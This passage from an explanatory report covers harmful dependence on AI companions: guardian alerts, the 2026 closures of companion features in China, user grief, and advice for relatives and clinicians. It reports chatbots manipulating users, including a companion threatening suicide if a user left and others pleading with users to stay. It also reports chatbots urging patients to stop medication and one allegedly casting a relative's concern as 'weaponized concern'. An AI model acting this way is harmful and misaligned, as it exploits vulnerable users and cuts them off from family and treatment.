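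Parents of minors may learn more. In China, a guardian who sees the overview of a child's use might notice that the child talks to a chatbot for five hours every night. China's rules don't define which risks should trigger a safety alert to a guardian, so a provider could include dependence. Most of the US state laws also require parental controls, such as tools for managing screen time, but a parent has to use them and recognise the problem.

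These alerts would probably miss two users described earlier. One applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to the ChatGPT model their companion had run on. Nothing about that suggests suicide, and in China it would be hard to call the cost a major loss of property. The other wanted to leave a companion that threatened to kill itself if she left. Software might flag such a conversation for mentioning suicide, but a careful reviewer would probably not send a notice because the threat came from the AI.

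There are good reasons to be slower to alert someone about dependence than about a suicidal crisis. Dependence usually leaves more time to act, and it is harder to recognise, so false alarms would be more likely. An alert about dependence would also have to reveal the relationship, whereas OpenAI can tell a user's sister that suicide came up without mentioning that the user regards ChatGPT as a husband.

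Users could agree to such an alert in advance. For example, someone who feared relapsing into all-night conversations could ask a provider to tell a chosen friend if it happened for two weeks straight. OpenAI already has most of what it would need to offer this, including a way to invite the friend and a short notice that leaves out the chats.

The table compares who hears what under the current schemes and under Adam's Law, which is still to come.

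| Scheme | Trigger | Who is alerted | Did the user consent? | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, for adults | Talk of suicide that reviewers consider a serious concern | One adult the user named | Yes, and the user can withdraw | That suicide came up; nothing from the chat |
| ChatGPT's parental alerts | Signs of acute distress | A linked parent or guardian; in rare cases, police | The family must have linked the accounts | That there are signs of distress |
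| China, users of any age | Major loss of property, or a clear threat to life or health | The guardian or emergency contact | Users must supply the details to register | The rules don't specify |
| China, mode for minors | Safety risks, which the rules don't define | The guardian | The rules don't require the child's consent | Safety alerts and an overview of use |
| New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Nobody; the service refers the user to crisis help | Not applicable | Nothing |
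| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | A credible, imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | A linked parent, though a direct route to a crisis line may be enough | Depends on a link to the parent | Notice of the threat |

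## What happens when an AI relationship is ended from outside?

A provider that notices a harmful relationship can end it as well as alert someone, because it runs the AI. A bank that stops a payment to a romance fraudster cannot end the relationship. In the summer of 2026, three of China's largest technology companies ended AI relationships for all their users, whether or not the relationships were harmful.

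### The closures in China

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each run a general-purpose AI app in which users could create characters with a personality and voice of their own. People made lovers, video game heroes, and copies of dead relatives or former partners. All three companies closed these features around 15 July, when China's new rules for companion services took effect. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, set out what each company did:

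| App | Closing date | What happened to old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Yuanbao | 30 June | They disappeared from the app at closure |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 10 or 15 July; its notices differ | Users lost access at closure |
| ByteDance's Doubao | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |

Doubao users learned of the closure on 3 July, 12 days before it happened. We don't know how many relationships ended. ByteDance last gave a count of characters in 2024, when users had created more than 8 million on Doubao, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*.

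The rules did not require companies to close these services to adults. Their ban on virtual partners and relatives covers only minors. For adults, a provider that finds a major safety risk must take steps such as restricting or stopping the service. A company could therefore have kept the characters for adults and added the required reminders and emergency contacts. Several dedicated companion apps stayed open, including ByteDance's own Maoxiang.

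It is less clear why the companies went further. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba cited uncertainty about the rules, because regulators had not yet published detailed standards. Doubao's stated reason was "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features with little commercial value.

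The rules probably prompted the closures, but the companies chose how far to go and how fast. According to Just Security, providers must file a safety assessment once a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Maoxiang stayed open with about 3.9 million monthly users, so avoiding the assessment can't fully explain the closures.

The rules give little guidance on how to end a service well. Providers must let users copy their chats and must announce a closure in advance if they can. But the rules set no minimum notice period and don't require the copy to be in a form another app can use. Some Doubao users complained that they had no easy way to export their chats, and the company's notice suggested taking screenshots.

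### How users reacted

*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Some parents were relieved because they had worried about how much their young children used AI companions.

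Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts about the closures on RedNote, a Chinese social media app, along with about 3,400 comments and replies. They chose the posts for variety, so we can't use them to estimate what share of users grieved. People who didn't mind the closures probably posted less about them. Of the 34 chosen posts that dated from after the closures, 14 had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions.

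Many users tried to rebuild their companion elsewhere. They saved their chats, wrote descriptions of the character and loaded both into another app or a model on their own computer. One user found that the companion still knew details from earlier conversations and talked naturally. Another's companion referred to events that had never happened, and a third user felt they had lost their lover for a second time. Saved chats record what a companion said, but how it behaves also depends on the model, the memory system and features such as voice or unprompted messages.

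Other users tried to get their original companions back. They complained to the companies, regulators and consumer agencies, and organised boycotts. Some wanted to leave bad reviews for Maoxiang to pressure ByteDance, but Maoxiang's users objected that this could endanger their own companions. Some said they would have accepted identity checks or a charge to keep their companions.

### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

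For the user, a relationship can also end while the app keeps running. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after action by Italy's data protection authority. Users could still talk to the companion, but some felt it had become someone else. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) calls this identity discontinuity and links it to mourning and worse mental health.

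OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had been talking to. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the online #Keep4o protest that followed. Some users had relied on GPT-4o for practical tasks, while others saw it as an irreplaceable companion. Users also cared about whether they could still choose their model.

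*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about these two changes. Both caused a backlash, but the Replika posts contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion's personality completely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

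The same researchers checked whether users were grieving or just disappointed with a product by asking Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything else on the list except the pet, but not to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss. This suggests that they saw it as more than a product, although people are often poor at predicting their own feelings.

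The companion app Soulmate shut down with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, collected written answers from 58 of its users around the time of the closure. Most felt the closure as both an emotional and a technological loss. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often described it as a literal or metaphorical death, and that many tried to recreate the companion on another platform.

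All of these studies probably over-represent the people who were most upset. Do and colleagues looked more broadly, comparing 19 closures and other changes using 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the affected apps. They used software to search each post for signs of distress, then compared the two weeks after each change with the trend over the previous 90 days, allowing for shifts in unrelated communities, such as one about films.

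After an average event, the odds of a post containing anxious language rose by about 10%, stressed language by 6% and suicidal language by 11%. These changes are small. If one post in 100 had contained suicidal language before, about 1.1 in 100 would have contained it afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is also uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The software detected this language from words and short phrases, so it may have mistaken some talk of a companion's "death" for suicidal thoughts.

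The type of change made a larger difference. When a company removed or severely restricted something the relationship depended on, the odds of suicidal language rose by a further 46% compared with other changes. A company could make such a change while keeping the app open, as happened with Replika. A provider that removes one feature to protect a user therefore can't assume that this will be gentler than closing the app.

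### Why a sudden ending hurts

A sudden shutdown takes away the user's chance to choose when and how to say goodbye. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed discussions in AI companion communities and found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure, though they may have been less attached or more ready to leave. People who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying repeatedly to fix the companion. A company that knows its decision is final should probably say so clearly.

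Other people may not regard the loss as real. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), a doctoral student who researches AI companionship says that society doesn't recognise this grief, and that users can recover only when someone acknowledges it. No study described here has tested that claim, but romance fraud victims also struggle when relatives care only about the money. The Chinese users could at least turn to each other. They shared export tools, and one helped another sort saved chats, but someone whose parent or partner deletes a single app has no such group.

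A closure also removes support without replacing it. *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) mentions a woman who said that people called her melodramatic when she talked about her misfortunes, and that only AI listened. A lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai told The Information that she expected to feel much worse without her companion, which she saw as family or even a lover. The rules ban such relationships for someone her age, so ByteDance had to end hers, but it could have done so more carefully.

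### Does the distress pass?

One could argue that a clean break does more good than harm because users are upset for a few weeks and then depend less on AI. Some evidence suggests that the distress fades. In the Reddit study, the odds of stressed language fell by about 0.4% a day after an average event. At that rate, the initial rise would disappear after about 15 days, one day after the study's follow-up ended. Lonely language rose much more when the company gave users no practical help with the change, but that difference was shrinking fast enough to disappear in about ten days.

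However, these figures describe communities rather than individuals. Posts may have become calmer because users recovered, because the most distressed people stopped posting, or because they found a new companion. Some signs of distress also didn't fade, as depressed language tended to increase in the two weeks after changes the company had not properly announced, compared with those it had.

There is very little evidence about whether dependence falls afterwards. One RedNote user described saying goodbye and relying on themselves from then on. Another user, surnamed Chen, had created a copy of her ex-boyfriend on Doubao and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that her chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, yet after the closure she moved her data to Maoxiang, then paid to create another copy on a different platform. Neither felt the same,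 and she said she would pay to have the original back.

None of these studies followed the same users for long enough to settle the question. Yuan and colleagues stopped collecting posts less than four weeks after Doubao's closure, and Banks questioned Soulmate users only around the time of the shutdown. Researchers would need to survey people before a closure and regularly for at least a year afterwards, asking about their mood, sleep, contact with other people and use of other AI companions. Users of a similar app that stayed open could be the comparison group.

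Character.AI's possible closure may provide an opportunity to study such endings. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, when it had about 12 million monthly users, and said it might close if it found no viable buyer, according to ifanr's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). Users would be able to export their data, but the company did not promise that their characters could continue elsewhere.

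### Moving to another app

Chen's search for a replacement is displacement, like a fraud victim's move to a second bank. Just Security warns that users could move to smaller apps that are slower to comply with the rules, which would leave regulators trying to catch harm after it has happened.

But displacement works less well for AI users. A fraud victim who changes banks can still pay the same fraudster, whereas a user who changes apps may get a companion that feels like a stranger. Some users may then give up, while others may spend even more time trying to restore what they had.

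Displacement is almost always bad in romance fraud, because the victim keeps losing money. With AI companions, the effect depends on where the user goes, since a new app might have better or worse safeguards than the old one. Singapore can send a restriction order to seven banks at once, but even if a regulator closed every companion app on the same day, users could still run a model at home.

ByteDance encouraged users to move from Doubao to Maoxiang. If the aim was to reduce dependence, this makes sense only if Maoxiang protects users better than Doubao did. ByteDance runs both apps, so it could probably find out how many people moved and whether they now spend more or less time talking to their characters.

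### Gentler endings

Do and colleagues catalogued 30 closures and other disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026. In 20 of them, the company gave no adequate notice. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a way to export chats, temporary access to the old model, a refund or a farewell. Researchers and users have proposed several improvements, but there is little evidence for them.

| Measure | Evidence in favour | Reason for doubt |
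|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were more attached | Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and many still described the closure as a death |
| Export of chats and other practical help | Lonely language on Reddit rose less when the company offered some help | The study can't separate the effect of exports from that of refunds or other help |
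| Gradual reduction | No direct test, but participants in the four-week UK trial came to like the more reserved AI better over time | Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day before ending open-ended chat, and some still found the loss very distressing |
| Human support | Researchers recommend it, but nobody has compared endings with and without it | The company would have to find willing users and suitable people to help them |

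Advance notice has the best evidence behind it, because Kim and colleagues directly compared endings with and without warning. But ending an interaction in an experiment is much easier than ending a two-year relationship. Notice also helps only if people can use it, for example to save their chats or arrange to see a friend on the last evening. Users may also want a goodbye message, but the company would have to make sure the AI didn't plead with them to stay, as some companions do.

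Saved chats could help some people remember and others let go, but they could also keep someone like Chen trying to rebuild the companion. After the closures in China, Doubao's users could read their old conversations for three months, while Qwen's could not. Researchers could study the effect of saved chats by asking former users of both apps how they are now, but the comparison would be rough because the two groups may have differed from the start.

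Gradual reduction would be fairly easy to test when a company has already decided to close a service. The company could give all users 30 days' notice, then randomly give half of them a daily limit that shrinks each week, while the others keep full access until the service closes. Surveys of both groups six months later could show whether they were still distressed and whether they had found a replacement.

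If a companion were encouraging someone to hurt themselves, the provider would need to stop those conversations at once rather than end them slowly. It could still let the user keep a copy of the chats and offer to connect them with a person.

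## What can family, friends and clinicians do?

Relatives are often the first to notice that something is wrong, because they know what the person used to be like and can see changes, such as no longer coming to dinner. But they can't delay a bank transfer or change how an AI companion replies.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. The Human Line Project, a Canadian support organisation, collected the reports through an online form. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others who knew a user wrote the other 90.

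| Mentioned in the report | Users' own reports | Reports by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight (no longer recognising that one is ill) | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Loss of sleep | 19% | 12% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21% | 4% |
| Companionship as a reason for using it | 32% | 8% |

Relatives and friends mostly described someone withdrawing from them. They rarely mentioned what the person wanted from the chatbot, or that the person couldn't stop using it. These differences from the reports of people describing their own use don't prove that relatives notice more, because the two groups described different people and nobody verified the reports. People who don't recognize their own problem are also unlikely to report it, and the relatives' form asked directly about isolation. Still, a relative may well know that something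 is wrong without knowing what the person gets from the AI.

### The father who went to the bank

The FCA describes a father who told staff at a local bank branch that his child was a victim of romance fraud and had underlying vulnerabilities. The bank did nothing, and the fraud continued for nearly 18 months. The customer lost £121,000 in total, though some of that may have been lost before the father told the bank.

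Other families in the FCA's review also reported frauds, but the firms were reluctant to act because the relatives had no authority over the account. Not every relative is honest, but a bank can listen to a father, review the account and call the customer without telling the father anything.

The FCA says it may be appropriate for a firm to engage with a relative or friend who has no formal authorisation if it is concerned about a customer's understanding or capacity to make decisions, or sees signs of coercion or fraud. The firm must still have robust safeguarding processes and comply with data protection law. The decision is the firm's, so a relative can point to this guidance but can't insist. It probably helps to bring details the bank can check, such as the names of the people receiving the money, and to ask staff to record the warning on the account.

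Families can also arrange formal authority in advance, such as a power of attorney. After a fraud has begun, an American family can ask a court for conservatorship, which puts someone else in charge of the person's money. The gerontologist Marti DeLiema told AARP that courts set a very high bar for this and that the legal battle can fracture a family, so she regards it as a last resort.

### Talking to someone who denies the fraud

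People who work with fraud victims mostly advise relatives to start slowly. DeLiema suggests showing a genuine interest in the victim's life before questioning anything. Later, the relative can point out details that don't make sense, such as a request for money from someone the victim has never met. The social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis hopes that questions about these details will let victims "quietly realize that it's a scam" for themselves. That way, they don't have to admit defeat in front of the family.

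The table sets this advice beside the closest evidence for it.

| Advice | Who gives it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about scams before anything happens | Peter Lichtenberg, a neuropsychologist, and April Helm, whose mother was a victim | Telephone experiments in which warnings helped |
| Avoid blame and ridicule | DeLiema | Victims' accounts, such as that of the woman who cut off a close friend for calling her relationship a scam |
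| Ask questions | DeLiema and Pratkanis | Cases in the FCA's review where questions from bank staff helped, with no comparison group |
| Check facts together | Bank staff in the same review | Mixed: some checks exposed the fraudster, but Jean Booth kept paying after hers |
| Find out what need the fraudster is meeting | Lichtenberg | Interviews with victims and families, in which isolation, depression and a lack of purpose emerged as possible risk factors |
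| Ask someone the victim trusts more to talk to them | Pratkanis | Police broke the news in most of Whitty's cases that ended with the truth, but federal officers couldn't persuade Helm's mother |

Only the first piece of advice has been tested in experiments, and the warnings in those experiments came from strangers. The rest is based on experience. It's sensible and fairly consistent, but the people giving it can't know what would have happened if the family had been blunter. Researchers could test it by coaching some worried relatives to ask questions and giving others an ordinary leaflet about fraud. Six months later, they could compare how much money each victim had sent and whether the victim still spoke to the relative.

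### How confrontation can deepen secrecy

After a row with a relative, a victim of romance fraud knows which subjects to avoid, and may stop mentioning the partner, take calls in another room and have an answer ready for the bank. The relative then knows less than before, and the fraudster can cite the row as proof that the family is against the couple.

An AI can have a similar effect without anyone planning it, because the user can ask it what to make of a relative's concern. The legal complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026) describes a man who became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. In July 2025 his former girlfriend urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity". The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later produced reports treating her attempts to get him help as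 "weaponized concern", and that he sent these reports to her family and colleagues. These are allegations, and she had not seen his full conversations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists another case, in which a mother reported that a chatbot had advised her son to stop taking his medication and described his parents as dangerous.

A relative should therefore assume that the user may paste any text message into the chat and ask for an opinion. "You're obsessed with that thing" gives the AI much more to sympathise about than "I'd like to see you on Thursday". But a gentle tone is no guarantee, since the advice to see a professional was reasonable.

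### What support groups have learned

Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project in 2025, after a relative who believed ChatGPT was sentient spent three weeks in hospital. Its online group, which doesn't offer therapy, has around 200 members, including people coming out of delusions and the families of people still in them. Members can find someone to talk to at any hour and join four video meetings a week, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

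Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* reports that the group's organisers have had most success with people who already doubted their beliefs. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, thought he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he became less certain when the authorities he contacted didn't reply. He then asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the claims, and it eventually told him they weren't possible. A man called James, who had spent $900 on a computer to "free" ChatGPT, recognised himself in a newspaper article about Brooks, and Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, recognised himself when he saw Brooks on television.

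In these accounts, none of the three men changed his mind because a relative won an argument. A relative might do better to pass on a story like Brooks's, or suggest putting the same claim to a different AI in a new conversation. But the second AI might agree with the claim too. The group's moderators find spiritual beliefs harder to shift than scientific ones, because no test can disprove them.

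We mostly hear from people who have come out of these beliefs. But Brooks gets just as many emails from people who still hold them and insist that his discovery was real. Some members of the group also relapse, and moderators contact them to tell them they can come back.

The group may offer relatives more support than solutions. One co-founder, who goes by Dex, joined hoping to reach his wife, who believed she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He never found a way, and they are divorcing. He now helps others, including Marie, who is worried about her mother and can now talk about it without wondering whether her husband is tired of listening. Families have a separate channel because it can hurt to hear someone speak fondly of a chatbot when your own marriage has just ended over one.

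### What came before improvement in clinical cases

Doctors seem to rarely record severe cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* identified 28 patients with what it classed as AI psychosis, or 0.013% of those receiving mental health care. That count leaves out anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) gives the most useful account for families. It describes a 19-year-old man with psychosis who had hardly improved after six weeks of medication. His parents reported that he was becoming more secretive. A peer-support worker gained his trust and learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The man thought all chemicals were poisons, and the chatbot agreed and encouraged him to skip doses.

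The team told the patient they were concerned that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but didn't argue about whether Noah was right. Over four weekly sessions, they explained how chatbots come to agree with people. With his agreement, they replaced his tablets with long-acting injections. They also drew up a safety plan with him: he would delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only briefly and under supervision, and go to a group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

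We can't tell which part of this worked. The injections may account for most of his improvement, since his condition closely followed how regularly he had them. But the missed doses came to light through the peer-support worker's rapport with him.

Other patients also improved after several things had changed at once. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose partner and friend took him to hospital. He had slept about five hours in six nights after taking several drugs, and ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking his prescribed medication. Doctors detained him, helped him sleep and gave him medication and therapy, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". He improved within two weeks, although a longer voluntary hospital stay followed. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were a more likely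 cause than the chatbot.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot. Her manic symptoms disappeared during three weeks of intensive treatment at home, but she later became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Her parents might have missed the illness if they had treated the phone as the whole problem.

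These patients had psychosis or mania, so we can learn little from their cases about someone who is dependent on an AI companion but not deluded. Taking the AI away could also go worse outside hospital, where no staff are present. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that suddenly losing the AI may be riskier for people with delusional attachments.

Clinicians can start with the questions Shah and Morrin suggest: which chatbot a patient uses, how often, what for, and how it affects their work and relationships. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas would also ask about secrecy. A relative can raise the subject if the doctor doesn't. Doctors may need the patient's permission to discuss the case with the family, but they can usually listen to what relatives tell them without it.

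### Asking the AI provider to act

A relative could ask a provider to review an account, respond to a threat or stop the AI encouraging a dangerous belief. But OpenAI's listed reporting routes are for content, such as a ChatGPT conversation or a shared link, and none is for concern about a person. To report a conversation from within ChatGPT, a relative would need to have it open, and most have never seen it.

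Doe, the woman in the sleep apnoea case, wrote to OpenAI in November 2025. She gave the man's name and email address, said that he was stalking her with ChatGPT's help and asked for a permanent ban. According to her complaint, OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. She also alleges that OpenAI's software had shut down his account in August for activity related to weapons of mass casualty, and that staff restored it a day later.

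She sued in April 2026, after police had arrested him on charges that included making bomb threats. Futurism reports that OpenAI then said it had suspended his accounts. A judge said his account would stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

One disputed case can't show how often providers act on reports from relatives. We would need to know how many they receive and what they do about each. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke access when someone tries to use its tools to plan violence. A relative who reports a specific threat, with dates and screenshots, therefore has the strongest case, but should call the police first. Someone who talks to an AI companion all evening has probably broken no rule, so it makes more sense to ask them to change the settings or name a relative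 as their trusted contact.

### A brother and his sister

Suppose a man learns that his sister has stopped seeing her friends and talks to an AI companion for six hours a day. He can't tell from the hours alone whether she is being harmed. Six hours is a lot, but Morrin and colleagues counted use as intensive only if it filled most of the person's waking hours or repeatedly lasted eight hours or overnight.

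A relative worried about a woman's relationship with an AI companion should first find out whether she became isolated before or after she started using it. If her friends drifted away after a divorce and the companion came later, it may be the only company she has. If she began cancelling plans so she could talk to it, the relative has more reason to worry. He should also find out whether she is sleeping, eating and getting to work, and whether she has been mentally ill before. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a Korean psychiatrist reported that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, so heavier use may be a symptom. He can ask her friends how she has seemed without telling them about the companion.

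A man worried about a relative's relationship with an AI might begin with "I've missed you. Can I bring dinner round on Thursday?" Over dinner he could ask what she likes talking to it about, and let her answer. He doesn't need to tell her it's only a program. If she says it understands her better than the family does, he could ask what it gets right.

On another visit he can mention one thing he has noticed, such as "You said you were up until four again. How was work?" If she agrees that something is wrong, they could choose a small change together, perhaps leaving her phone outside the bedroom or seeing one friend on Saturday, and talk again in two weeks. If she doesn't want to discuss it, he could also follow OpenAI's advice to trusted contacts, which is to respect her choice if she seems safe, offer to bring in someone else she trusts, and agree when to speak next. He shouldn't secretly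 delete the app, because she could reinstall it in a minute and would have good reason to stop talking to him.

How quickly he needs to act depends on what he finds.

| What he notices | What he can do |
|---|---|
| She sees less of her friends but sleeps, works and enjoys other things | Keep visiting, invite her out and ask again in a few weeks |
| She is losing sleep, missing work or failing to cut down | Encourage her to see a doctor and offer to go with her |
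| She has barely slept for days, talks unusually fast, believes she has a special mission, or has stopped prescribed medication on the AI's advice | Get medical help the same day, even if she says she has never felt better |
| She has a plan to kill herself, threatens someone, or can't stay safe | Call the emergency services |

The brother should also get help the same day if his sister comes to believe that a relative is spying on her or wants to harm her. Fortune (2025) reports on a lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. Police said her son killed her and then himself in the home they shared, and the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. If the sister suspects her brother, someone else should talk to her, and he shouldn't visit her alone to prove her wrong.

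## How sure must an outsider be before overriding an adult's choice?

If a brother wrongly suspects that his sister's AI companion is harming her, asking how she is sleeping does little harm. A mistake harms her far more if a company alerts her family or a court takes control of her money, so the company or court needs better evidence. Software can look for that evidence in more conversations than people could read, but it also makes mistakes.

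### What software can detect

Nguyen and colleagues drew on 44 earlier studies to list 14 behaviours that may indicate over-reliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified. A separate list covers 35 kinds of harm, such as distress or a damaged relationship. They counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI. Grief over a death in the family, for example, wouldn't count just because someone told an AI companion about it.

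Three to five researchers labelled each of the 114 conversations message by message, and kept a label only if most of them agreed. Their agreement was fairly good before they discussed the labels, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, but five conversations contained about 61% of those messages.

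The researchers then tested how well three openly available language models could detect each behaviour. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real examples a model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their targets, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The best score for letting the AI judge one's feelings was 0.93. Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the most widespread behaviour, but its score only just reached 0.70, probably because it closely resembles ordinary friendly talk.

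The models missed every example of the other two behaviours, which were having no need to talk to other people and returning to the AI compulsively. There were only five examples of the first and one of the second, too few for a fair test. But detecting these behaviours would be especially useful to an outsider, because they suggest isolation and loss of control. A record of when someone uses the AI might reveal compulsive use better than the messages do.

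The software would also do worse in real use than these scores suggest. In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour. In the actual conversations, users claimed an exclusive bond with the AI in only about 16 of 12,726 messages. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the others would raise about 127 false alarms while finding at most 16 real examples. The researchers also removed 41 transcripts of role-played stories by hand, whereas a provider's software would have to distinguish fiction from real heartbreak itself.

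The chat histories are also too short to show many of the recurring patterns that Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable timestamps, half had histories that covered about two and a half hours or less. Providers have much longer records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. The company tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence.

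### How common is over-reliance?

The most widely quoted estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs included exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to the usual meaning of over-reliance.

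Other studies have produced very different figures. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic published the rates for attachment and reliance. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a questionnaire survey.

| Who or what was counted | What counted as a sign | Rate |
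|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in a week | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT messages | The same | 0.03% |
| Claude conversations | Severe attachment, such as "I don't know who I am without you" | About 0.08% (1 in 1,200) |
| Claude conversations | Severe reliance, such as being unable to get through the day without the AI | About 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
| Donated Character.AI and Replika conversations | At least one behaviour linked to over-reliance | 63.2% |
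| 1,000 chatbot users | Light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire | 76% |

These figures measure different things. Most people use ChatGPT and Claude for other purposes, whereas the donated conversations came from companion apps. A questionnaire can also detect mild dependence that never appears in a chat. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against treating a dependence score as proof of addiction or harm. Seeking comfort from an AI is too common to be a useful sign. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other mental health help.

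OpenAI's 0.15% estimate is uncertain. The company said that its estimates might change materially and that it had to accept some false positives from its software to find enough real cases. If the software wrongly flagged even one user in 1,000, false alarms could make up most of the 0.15%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gives no new rate but reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. At the old rate, about 1.35 million of them would show these signs.

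### Most alerts could be wrong

Suppose a service has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are over-reliant. A detector that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so most of its alerts would be wrong.

| | Wrongly flags 1% of other users | Wrongly flags 0.1% of other users |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant users it finds | 1,350 | 1,350 |
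| Over-reliant users it misses | 150 | 150 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | About 999 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 12% | About 57% |

The false alarms outnumber the real cases because the detector checks 998,500 people who aren't over-reliant. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Human review would help. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the real cases and mistakenly confirmed 10% of the false alarms, about 55% of the first detector's confirmed alerts would be real cases, as would about 92% of the second's. But reviewers would reject 135 real cases, bringing the total missed to 285 of the 1,500 people. They would also have to read the private conversations of thousands of people who were fine.

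These reviewers are hypothetical too, and real ones might disagree more. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Judging whether a stranger relies too much on an AI is probably no easier.

Reviewing every flag by hand would also take too many people. Among 900 million weekly users, the first detector would flag about 10 million. If each review took 15 minutes, the company would need around 64,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI can check its Trusted Contact alerts with a small team partly because they cover only self-harm, and only users who have signed up.

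A provider could instead wait until the software had flagged someone in two separate weeks. This would cut the first detector's false alarms from 9,985 to about 100 only if its mistakes were random. They wouldn't be, because someone who writes romantic fiction every evening could set it off every week.

### The evidence needed depends on the response

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a question on the user's screen. Suppose a correct alert does good B, a false alarm does harm C, and the probability that an alert is correct is p. Acting on an alert does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C / (B + C).

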